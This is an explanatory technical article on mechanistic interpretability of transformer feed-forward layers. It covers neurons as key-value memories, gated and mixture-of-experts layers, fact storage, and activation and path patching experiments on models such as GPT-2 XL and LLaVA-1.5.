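# How feed-forward layers in large transformers build task-relevant representations from what attention has gathered

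## What do attention and feed-forward layers each do?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, while feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) or FFNs, process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Researchers who study the computations inside these models often say that attention gathers the relevant inputs and feed-forward layers turn them into the content that the task needs. Part of that description follows from the architecture, but the rest is a claim about what models learn, which only experiments can settle.

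### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. Each vector had 512 numbers in the 2017 transformer and has 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The model keeps one running vector per token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing of its own, and a layer can influence later layers only through what it adds. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

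One attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it make up a block. If h stands for the vectors of all tokens as they enter a block, the block computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + FF(h′)

The feed-forward layer takes h′ as input, not h, so the vectors it works on already include the contribution of the attention layer in the same block. Real models also rescale the vectors around each layer, which is called normalisation. These equations leave it out because, for any one input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

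Applying the two equations block after block shows that a token's final vector is its starting vector plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer at that position. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers treat each layer's output as a separate contribution.

### What each layer can and cannot do

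An attention layer computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each position it may use, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

Attn(h) at position t = Σₛ Aₜₛ · W_O W_V hₛ

Here Aₜₛ is the weight that position t gives to position s, W_V turns the vector at s into its value, and W_O turns the result into a vector the layer can add to the residual stream. A layer runs many such units, called heads, in parallel and sums their outputs. Language models block attention to later positions, so information flows only forward through the text.

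The feed-forward layer has no sum over positions. In the words of Vaswani and colleagues, the model applies it "to each position separately and identically". In its plain form it consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

FF(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In the 2017 model, W₁ expanded the 512 numbers to 2,048, σ set the negative ones to zero, and W₂ reduced the result to 512. Each of the 2,048 hidden units is a neuron, with an input pattern it responds to (its key) and a vector it adds when active (its value).

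Since x is the vector of a single token, two prompts that produce the same h′ at some position will get the same feed-forward output there, even if they differ elsewhere. Any information in that output about other parts of the prompt must have arrived through attention, in this block or an earlier one. The rest comes from the token itself or from the layer's weights. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a model with no layers, which can only predict the next token from the present one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Adding any number of feed-forward layers without attention would still give that model no information about the rest of the sentence.

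It follows from the equations that feed-forward layers cannot gather information from other positions. Experiments are needed to show how much of the processing they do, because the equations also allow attention to do a good share of it. An attention weight depends on the vectors at two positions, so attention can detect a match between them, and W_V and W_O can change the information as it moves.

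### Gated layers and mixtures of experts

Few current models use the plain two-matrix layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions in which the hidden units are products of two separate projections of the input. The version that caught on, SwiGLU, is

FF(x) = W₂ (Swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx)

where Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. One projection acts as a gate on the other: a hidden unit whose gate is near zero adds almost nothing, whatever the other projection gives. The layer now needs three matrices, so Shazeer cut the hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the models the same size. Prediction error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, fell from 1.677 with the plain layer to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition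 Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted it.

Many of the largest models go further and replace the single feed-forward layer in a block with a collection of them, called experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the usual formula for such a mixture of experts:

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

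A small network called the router scores every expert Eᵢ for the current token, and the layer runs only the top k and weights their outputs by gᵢ. *MoRE* (2026) notes that each expert is usually a SwiGLU network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 blocks, each with 384 such experts plus one that processes every token. Each token runs through six of the 384, and so uses only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The router also works from one token's vector, except in the first three blocks of DeepSeek-V4, where a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's identity. The layer therefore still processes each position separately, but it uses different sets of neurons for different tokens.

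Other recent designs depart further from the block equations. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel residual streams per token and mixes them with learned matrices between layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines how the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses them. Because a token's final state in this design is no longer a simple sum of layer outputs, methods that rely on that sum need adapting. In Qwen3.5-2B, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), 18 of the 24 attention layers use a "linear" form of attention that requires less compute. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge that the two-line block equation simplifies frontier models but maintain that it describes most open model families. In all of these designs, feed-forward layers still process each token separately.

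### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model turns the image into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as its word vectors, and places them in the sequence. In LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), an existing image encoder called CLIP produced a vector for each patch of the image, and a single learned matrix converted those vectors into the space of word vectors.

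Many experiments in this field use LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced LLaVA's single matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input size to 336 by 336 pixels. At that size, CLIP divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), giving 576 visual tokens. These go into a language model that has 32 blocks in the 7-billion-parameter version (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) and no separate machinery for visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the later Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

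Some newer models also add image information above the input layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two group of image features into one visual token. The model then adds features from three depths of the image encoder to the visual tokens' vectors in the first three blocks. Part of what a visual token holds in block three therefore came from neither an attention layer nor a feed-forward layer, but text tokens can still get that information only through attention. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine released models that do something similar, in three distinct ways.

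### One question, from input to answer

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 receives a photograph of a dog on a beach, followed by the question "Is there a dog in the image?" and a request to answer with one word. The sequence begins with 576 visual tokens, perhaps forty of which cover the dog, and the question tokens come after them.

The visual tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no vector at a visual token can depend on the question. The model encodes the patches showing a dog in the same way whether the question is about dogs or umbrellas. It can first combine information from the image and the question at the text tokens.

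The model has to combine the relevant information by the last token of the prompt. It converts the final vector at that position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the first word of the answer comes from those probabilities. The last token is also the only position whose attention can reach the whole prompt. For the dog to make "Yes" more likely than "No", that final vector has to contain some information about the dog.

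The model could reach the answer "Yes" by at least three routes, which can't be told apart from its inputs and outputs alone. In the first, attention at the word "dog" might give heavy weight to the image patches that show the animal and add their values to the word's vector. Feed-forward layers at that position would then have the word and the matching image features in one input, and could add something that neither contained, roughly "the thing asked about is present". Attention at the last token would only have to copy it. In the second, the last token might collect the word and the image features separately, and its own feed-forward layers would combine them in later blocks. The third route hardly needs feed-forward layers. The query at the last token already carries "dog" and matches the keys of the dog patches, and the value that comes back directly pushes the output towards "Yes".

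### The account under test

Barez and colleagues write that attention primarily routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers "often" transform features and retrieve facts. For vision-language models, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, concluded that in deeper layers the last token's feed-forward layers "progressively accumulate a cross-modal and task-relevant representation". Together, these descriptions suggest that attention brings the relevant inputs to a token, and the feed-forward layers at that token turn them into content that the answer depends on. They also suggest that the feed-forward layers do more of this in later blocks and that, when there is an image, the content they add combines image and text. Some of these claims could be true of a model while others are false, so each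 key term needs a definition that a measurement can check.

Content is task-relevant if changing it changes the answer. A vector at the last token may well record that the sky is blue, but that information is irrelevant if replacing it doesn't change the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The usual test is to corrupt the input, then restore one internal vector to its value from the uncorrupted run. If noise on the photograph lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.5, and restoring one feed-forward output raises it to 0.7, that output has recovered half of the loss. The test is worth repeating with a question about a giraffe that isn't in the photograph. If restoring the output makes "Yes" more likely for that question too, the output carries a general bias towards agreement and nothing specific to the dog.

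"Cross-modal" is harder to pin down, because a residual stream can hold image information and text information side by side without any layer having combined them. On the loose reading, a vector is cross-modal if it changes when researchers swap the image and also changes when they swap the question. A stricter test uses two images, I and I′, and two questions, Q and Q′, and compares a layer's output m across all four pairings:

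m(I, Q) − m(I′, Q) − m(I, Q′) + m(I′, Q′)

If the layer merely adds an image part and a text part, this remainder is zero. A nonzero remainder depends on the particular pairing of image and question, as an answer about the dog must. The remainder will almost never be exactly zero in a real network, so its size and its effect on the answer matter. The account also requires that the feed-forward layer itself combined the image and the text. If the same remainder is already present in the layer's input, attention or an earlier layer combined them.

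Evidence that feed-forward layers build up a representation has to come from their own outputs, whose separate effects should continue across many later blocks rather than come down to one large contribution in the middle. The growing importance of the last token's vector towards the top of the stack can't show this, because the answer depends only on that token's final vector. Restoring it after the last block recovers the whole loss by construction, even in a model whose feed-forward layers contribute nothing. A late feed-forward layer that only widens a lead "Yes" already had would also show an effect, so the measurement must also establish that the layer added content that was not there before.

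## How does a feed-forward layer make new content from what attention brings?

A feed-forward layer adds content through its neurons. Rewriting the plain two-matrix layer as a sum over neurons, without the final bias, shows how:

FF(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

The layer computes a score for each neuron by taking the dot product of the incoming vector x with the neuron's key kᵢ and adding the neuron's bias bᵢ. The dot product is large when x points in a similar direction to the key. A non-linear function σ turns the score into an activation. ReLU, the function used in the 2017 transformer, replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive scores unchanged. The layer then multiplies each neuron's value vᵢ by its activation, sums the results, and adds that sum to the residual stream.

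Training fixes the keys and values, so the prompt affects only the activations. A value can point in a direction that x did not contain, so the layer can add something attention didn't bring. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula almost matches an older design called a neural memory, which compares a query with stored keys and returns a blend of stored values. The difference is that the weights in a neural memory sum to one, while the activations in a feed-forward layer don't have to.

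### Combining two signals

The following example simplifies a study of how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompt contains the name "Michael Jordan", and attention has copied a signal for the first name to the surname's position. Let a be 1 if the first name is Michael and b be 1 if the surname is Jordan, and otherwise 0. A neuron with key (1, 1), bias −1.5 and ReLU then gives:

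| Name | a | b | a + b − 1.5 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Michael Jackson | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neil Jordan | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the neuron's value vector is a direction that later layers treat as "plays basketball", the layer adds half of that vector for Michael Jordan and nothing for the other three.

A weighted sum can't do this, because any function L(a, b) = pa + qb + c satisfies L(1, 1) = L(1, 0) + L(0, 1) − L(0, 0). If it gives zero for the first three names, it must also give zero for the fourth. The test for cross-modal content uses the same arithmetic, and the neuron's remainder is 0.5.

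With weights of 0.25 on each signal, a weighted sum would also give Michael Jordan 0.5, but Michael Jackson and Neil Jordan would each get 0.25. If each name slightly raises the scores of several occupations, basketball could still score highest because both "Michael" and "Jordan" raise its score. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that any neuron detected the combination.

Gated layers can detect more directly when two signals, a and b, are both present. If one of the two projections in a SwiGLU unit outputs a and the other outputs b, the unit computes Swish(a) × b without needing a bias. The product is about 0.73 when both signals equal 1 and exactly zero when either is missing.

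### What keys respond to and what values promote

Geva and colleagues tested the idea that feed-forward layers act as memories, using a 16-block language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that most activated each one. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 65–80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in the first block responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last block responded to passages about television shows. Surface patterns, such as a shared last word, were most common up to block 9, and patterns of meaning, such as a shared topic, were most common in later blocks.

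These results don't show that each key stands for one thing. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and they saw only the text that activated each key most strongly.

The evidence on values was weaker. If a neuron stores a rule such as "after this pattern, expect that word", its value should give the highest score to the word that came next in its top example. Geva and colleagues found almost no such matches in the first ten blocks, and the rate then rose to only 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real but uncommon. Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the top-scoring word in their summed output was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron.

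Geva, Caciularu and colleagues followed up with *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), in which they looked for groups of words instead of a single next word. They used the logit lens, applying the model's final word-prediction step to each value, and had annotators look for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring words. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of those words belonged to a recognisable group, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

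The arithmetic behind this reading is simple. If a neuron with activation m adds mv to the residual stream, and the model predicted a word at once, the odds of word w would change by a factor of

exp(m e_w · v)

where e_w is the vector the model uses to score w. One value can thus raise a whole group of words together.

Geva and colleagues also asked whether feed-forward layers mostly raise good candidates or push down bad ones. In a 24-block GPT-2, they took the ten most influential neurons at each update and recorded the exponent in that formula. The highest exponent averaged 8.5 for words that rose to first place and stayed there, and 4.0 for words that lost first place. For the words that lost first place, the mean over the ten neurons was only 0.1, so they seemed to lose their lead mainly because others overtook them. To test the neurons' values, the researchers forced ten neurons whose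 values favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" to stay active. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the intervention somewhat reduced the model's general prediction accuracy.

Later work found more examples of suppression. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly affect predictions together. A language model classified about a fifth of these groups as suppressing particular words. In one example, removing two neurons in a late layer raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74.

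In early blocks, the words a value favours may have little to do with what the neuron does. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-block models and measured the angle between the word scores that each layer's output implies and the model's final word scores. For feed-forward layers, the angle stayed near 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° over the last four blocks. At angles near 85°, a layer's output has almost no direct effect on the final prediction, but it could still matter a great deal as input to later layers. For example, "plays basketball" could be a direction that later neurons use even though it corresponds to no word.

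### Sharing neurons between features and facts

A feature is any property of the input that a model represents, and a model may have to represent far more features than it has neurons. Superposition is the idea that it does so by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others, instead of its own neuron or dimension.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. When only the first is present, its dot product is 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the first feature. When two features are present, the dot product for each falls to 0.5, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare enough that few occur at once. High-dimensional spaces can hold vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles, so features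 can overlap much less than in this example. The drawback is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, which would fit the 3.6 patterns per neuron that the students found.

Facts can share neurons in the same way, and must do so if a layer is to hold as many as possible. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat a set of facts as a list that assigns an answer to each key, such as a capital to each country. A layer g stores the list if, for every key k, its output is closer to the right answer v than to any wrong answer v′:

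g(k) · v > g(k) · v′

Such a layer has a minimum size. With F keys and V possible answers, there are V^F different lists, so a layer that could store any of them needs at least F log₂ V bits. A million facts with a million possible answers take about 20 million bits, or 2.5 million parameters of 8 bits each. Giving each fact its own neuron would take far more parameters, because in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a neuron's key and value vectors use 8,192 parameters to store a fact that needs only 20 bits.

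Dugan and colleagues built layers by formula, without training, that come within a constant factor of this limit for some sets of answer vectors. The first part of the layer turns each key into a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and the second part expands the code into the answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, gave a simpler construction that adds all the facts together in the same neurons. The gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one is then at least

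1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the square root is interference from all the others. This bound holds when the keys and answers point evenly in all directions. Since md is proportional to the number of parameters W, the layer can store on the order of W / log W facts before interference swamps the signal.

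Both constructions prove that a layer can store facts this efficiently, but they don't show how trained models do it. Dugan and colleagues found that ordinary training produced layers whose capacity grew at a similar rate, so those layers probably don't store one fact per neuron either.

To make a stored fact usable, the layer must also give the right answer for slightly wrong inputs, because attention never delivers exactly the right key. The Michael Jordan neuron's activation, for example, falls to 0.3 if the first-name signal arrives as 0.8, and to zero if the signal arrives as 0.5. Garcia and colleagues found that a fact-storing layer on its own stored every fact as soon as the gap between right and wrong answers was positive. When they placed such a layer behind a trained attention layer, the model recalled facts reliably only once the gap was well above zero.

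In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues got one-block transformers to use feed-forward layers that store facts. When they swapped in a layer with different facts, the model gave the new answers without retraining. But they had to remove the residual connections and hold parts of the attention layer fixed so that the model couldn't bypass the feed-forward layer or store the facts elsewhere. Large language models have no such restrictions.

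### Looking up or computing

The equations of a feed-forward layer don't show whether it only looks up answers, as the word "memory" suggests, or also computes them, because a lookup table can reproduce any function on a finite set of inputs. Lookup and computation differ on inputs that were not in the training data. No rule gives a country's capital from its name, so a model must have stored each one, but a model that has learned to add can handle pairs of numbers it has never seen.

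Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-block transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The models saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, then answered nearly all of the others correctly, which they could not have done by only memorizing the training pairs. Setting the attention output to zero reduced accuracy to 0.88%, the same as guessing, and setting the feed-forward output to zero reduced it to 1.3%. So for this task, the common account is right that attention has to bring the two numbers together and the feed-forward layer has to work out the answer.

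Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, found a similar need for feed-forward layers in an artificial task where the input determines which operation the model should perform. Attention alone could not support this. In the trained model, one group of neurons handled sums and another handled maximums, and ablating either group selectively damaged its own operation. Because such a layer holds different procedures for different inputs, it does more than return stored answers, even though each neuron still has a key and a value.

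Large models seem to do some of both. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of at most 128 neurons that were necessary and sufficient for a prediction. A group was necessary if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it preserved the prediction when almost all the other neurons in the same layers were removed. They found a group that passed both tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

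Of the classified neuron groups, 42% completed stock phrases, which looks like lookup. One group of six neurons promotes "each" when "each other" is coming but not in other contexts. Only 3.7% of the groups fell under retrieval and computation. One of these, a group of eight neurons, contributes to addition. After "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three" with the group and "four" without it. Another group of 42 neurons supports multiplication in plain arithmetic, prime factors and unit conversions.

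The multiplication group is reused across such different wordings that it isn't tied to particular phrases. But its neurons could be either computing products or looking them up in a stored times table, which would be just as reusable. To tell which, researchers would need to test products that the model is unlikely to have memorised. For about nine prompts in ten, Shilov and colleagues found no small group of neurons that explained even one layer's contribution. Their method may have missed some groups, but many predictions may also depend on too many neurons at once for this kind of explanation.

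### Can researchers read single neurons?

If features overlap, the neurons may be the wrong units to study. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one feature.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder units with the original neurons on a standard set of tests in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. In one test, a language model describes what activates a unit, then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder units scored 0.78 out of 1 and neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. However, neurons in a randomly initialised layer scored 0.68,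 so all of these scores are close to that of an untrained layer.

In a blind human check, one of the researchers examined 50 units of each kind and found no clear pattern in 36 neurons and 35 autoencoder units. Ye and colleagues show that neurons are nearly as readable as autoencoder units, but not that they are easy to read. The students in the 2020 study found a pattern for every neuron, but they needed only three matching examples out of 25, and they worked with a smaller model of an older design.

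Neurons are more useful for finding which parts of a model matter for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons could almost entirely account for how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, which matched the best results from sparse autoencoders. When they used the individual numbers in the layer's output instead of its neurons, they needed about 100 times as many. They suggest that neurons are natural units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, whereas nothing in the architecture singles out the individual numbers of the output.

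They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Suppressing a small set of neurons associated with Texas made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions of this type that they tested, changing the activation of a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state. This fits the two-signal example, with "Texas" and "capital" as the signals and "Austin" as the new content, although the experiment doesn't show that any one neuron combines the two signals.

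Gating may make individual neurons harder to interpret. In the models that added numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113, the activations of many neurons rise and fall in waves as the correct answer goes from 0 to 112. Smithline and Mascioli found that a neuron's single strongest frequency accounted for an average of 0.34 of its variation in plain layers and 0.17 in gated ones, though the models solved the task equally well. A simple linear classifier could still recover the information from all the gated neurons together, and the main directions of variation across the whole gated layer were at least as wave-like as in plain layers.

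In one gated model, the two projections scored 0.36 and 0.37 separately, but their product scored only 0.22, which suggests that the multiplication lowers the score. We would expect such a drop, because multiplying two waves of different frequencies produces a mixture of two new waves, at the sum and difference of the original frequencies.

Llama-3.1-8B also has gated layers, and Arora and colleagues still found compact groups of neurons in it. They speculate that gating lets a layer hold more features while keeping few neurons active. Both results could be right, since they concern very different models and tasks. Failing to find neurons with a clear role in a gated layer is weak evidence that the layer isn't doing the computation.

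### What experts change

A mixture-of-experts layer uses the same kind of keys and values, but the router decides which of them a token can use. Smithline and Mascioli compared a plain layer with four experts in one-block models that add 7 to a three-digit number. The experts together had as many parameters as the plain layer, but each token used only one expert. When they removed the feed-forward output, the model trained with a plain layer got 12% of digits right, and the model trained with experts got 44%. Because the model with experts had less feed-forward capacity for each token, it had learned to do more of the computation in attention.

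The router's choices hardly mattered for this shift. A router frozen at its random starting values gave 49%, statistically indistinguishable from 44%. Shrinking the plain layer to the size of one expert gave 24%, so smaller capacity explains part of the effect and splitting tokens between experts explains the rest. When each token used two experts instead of one, the figure dropped to 19%.

The experts sometimes had recognisable roles. In one training run, a single expert received 88% of the tokens that needed 7 added, while another received 87% of those that needed a carried 1. In other runs the division was much less clear, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. An expert's role may therefore depend as much on chance early in training as on the structure of the task.

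It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. The shift towards attention had mostly disappeared with just two experts per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses seven. Smithline and Mascioli make no claim about models with many blocks, and they note that few studies have examined how mixture-of-experts models work internally. Shilov and colleagues cite one such study, of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which found that small sets of neurons carry out much of the computation there too. Arora and colleagues expect the division into experts to help with interpretation, because the router rules out most neurons before any can activate.

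## How can one tell which layer an answer depends on?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a layer by changing the layer's output while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. The most common experiment is activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another.

### Three runs and a recovery rate

Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model answers an ordinary prompt and researchers save its internal vectors. In the damaged run, they obscure or replace some of the information the answer depends on, which makes the right answer less likely. The patched run repeats the damaged run, except that researchers overwrite one vector, such as the output of the feed-forward layer in block 20 at the last token, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

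The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

R = (P_patched − P_damaged) / (P_clean − P_damaged)

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.3 after researchers swap the photograph of the dog for one of an empty beach, and 0.6 when they restore one feed-forward output. The rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. A negative rate means that restoring the output made the right answer even less likely.

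Patching can give a layer a score only for information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the damaged prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the damaged prompt is the original sentence in Italian, patching finds the parts that detect the language. A layer that only establishes that a place name comes next would score zero in the first comparison, because it does the same thing for both landmarks.

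### Restoring, removing and blocking

Restoring a clean vector tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while ablation tests whether a layer's output is necessary. Researchers run the undamaged prompt, replace the layer's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and check whether the model still gives the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zeros can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. Copying in the output from the damaged run is less disruptive, because it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

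Restoring and removing can give opposite results for the same layer. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| Experiment | Answer needs both A and B | Answer needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the damaged run | No recovery | Full recovery |
| Remove A from the clean run | Answer lost | Answer kept |

Restoring one layer at a time misses layers that depend on each other, and removing one at a time misses layers that can replace each other.

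Attention knockout tests whether an answer depends on a particular route between tokens. Researchers set chosen attention weights to zero, for example those from the last token to the 576 visual tokens in blocks 10 to 20, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. If the answer "Yes" becomes much less likely, it depended on that route. If nothing changes, the image may still have mattered, because its information could have reached the last token through the question's words or in other blocks. Knockout can show in which blocks information has to move between tokens, but it gives no direct evidence about what a feed-forward layer does with that information afterwards.

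### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Most later work in this area builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks, completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". To damage a prompt, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they repeated each test with ten noise samples. The average probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points, from about 27% to 8.5%.

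They then restored the residual stream at one token and one block at a time. The last token of the prompt stood out in the final blocks, as expected, and so did the last token of the subject's name about a third of the way up the model.

To separate the two kinds of layer, Meng and colleagues restored attention or feed-forward outputs instead of the whole stream. Single outputs had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers of one kind at once. The rates here divide each average gain by the average loss:

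| Restored | At which token | Gain in points | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one block | Last token of the name | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last token of the name | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the name | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 0.43 |

In a further experiment, the researchers again restored the residual stream at the last token of the name, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their damaged values. Restoring the stream in the lowest blocks now had little effect, while restoring it in higher blocks worked almost as well as before. When they held the attention outputs at their damaged values instead, they found no such difference between lower and higher blocks.

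The low blocks evidently contain a clean version of the name that doesn't help with the answer until the middle feed-forward layers have processed it. By the higher blocks, the stream contains something that later layers can use directly. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention in later blocks copies to the last token.

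A similar pattern appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first few blocks mattered more in those models. The last token of the name wasn't always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", the model seemed to retrieve the manufacturer at "Windows".

### Carrying information or creating it

A high recovery rate shows that a vector contains information the answer can use, but not which layer produced that information. The problem is most obvious for the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have added. It also affects the output of a single feed-forward layer, because that layer received clean inputs in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a late component can recover the answer even if an earlier one performed the key computation.

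This can be misleading, because restoring a layer's output can help recover the answer even if the layer only repeated a signal already in its input. The logit of a word is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose attention in block 20 adds a "Yes" signal worth 2 to the logit difference, and the feed-forward layer in block 25 detects that signal and adds 1 more in the same direction. The damaged run has neither contribution. Restoring the feed-forward output alone brings back 1 of the missing 3, a recovery rate of one third. A layer that had worked out "Yes" by comparing the question with the image could get the same rate.

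Path patching can separate these cases by changing a vector along one route and leaving the others alone. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, formalised the method by giving each route its own copy of the input. For one transformer block, that gives

h_next = h₀ + Attn(h₁) + FF(h₂ + Attn(h₃))

In an ordinary run, all four copies are the same. Researchers can measure what attention contributes without this feed-forward layer by making only h₁ clean, and what it contributes through the layer by making only h₃ clean.

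In the example, restoring the attention output in block 20 normally recovers all 3 points, because the feed-forward layer in block 25 responds to the restored signal. If researchers hold that layer at its damaged output, they still recover 2 points. Most of the answer signal therefore reaches the output without the layer, which only amplifies it. If the layer had been needed to work out the answer, holding it would have eliminated the recovery. Meng and colleagues saw that kind of loss in the low blocks, so their cutting experiment is better evidence that feed-forward layers create something than any of the recovery rates in the table.

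A layer may be necessary for an answer even if it doesn't combine its inputs. It could move a finished answer from a direction that later layers don't use to one that they do. To rule this out, researchers can restore two of the layer's inputs separately and then together.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit where this works cleanly. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring only the route that brings "Nobel" to the neuron, or only the one that brings "Peace", recovers nothing, but restoring both recovers the answer. If the layer merely passed signals on, the two separate effects would add up to the joint one. The remainder test for cross-modal content makes the same comparison with layer outputs instead of patching effects.

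Patching a layer's inputs separately can also show how much each route supplied. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that patching the attention output at the last token recovered only part of the difference between two runs. Patching the connection that bypasses attention recovered 0.469 of the difference, and the two routes together accounted for all of it. This shows where the information came from, but not how later layers used it.

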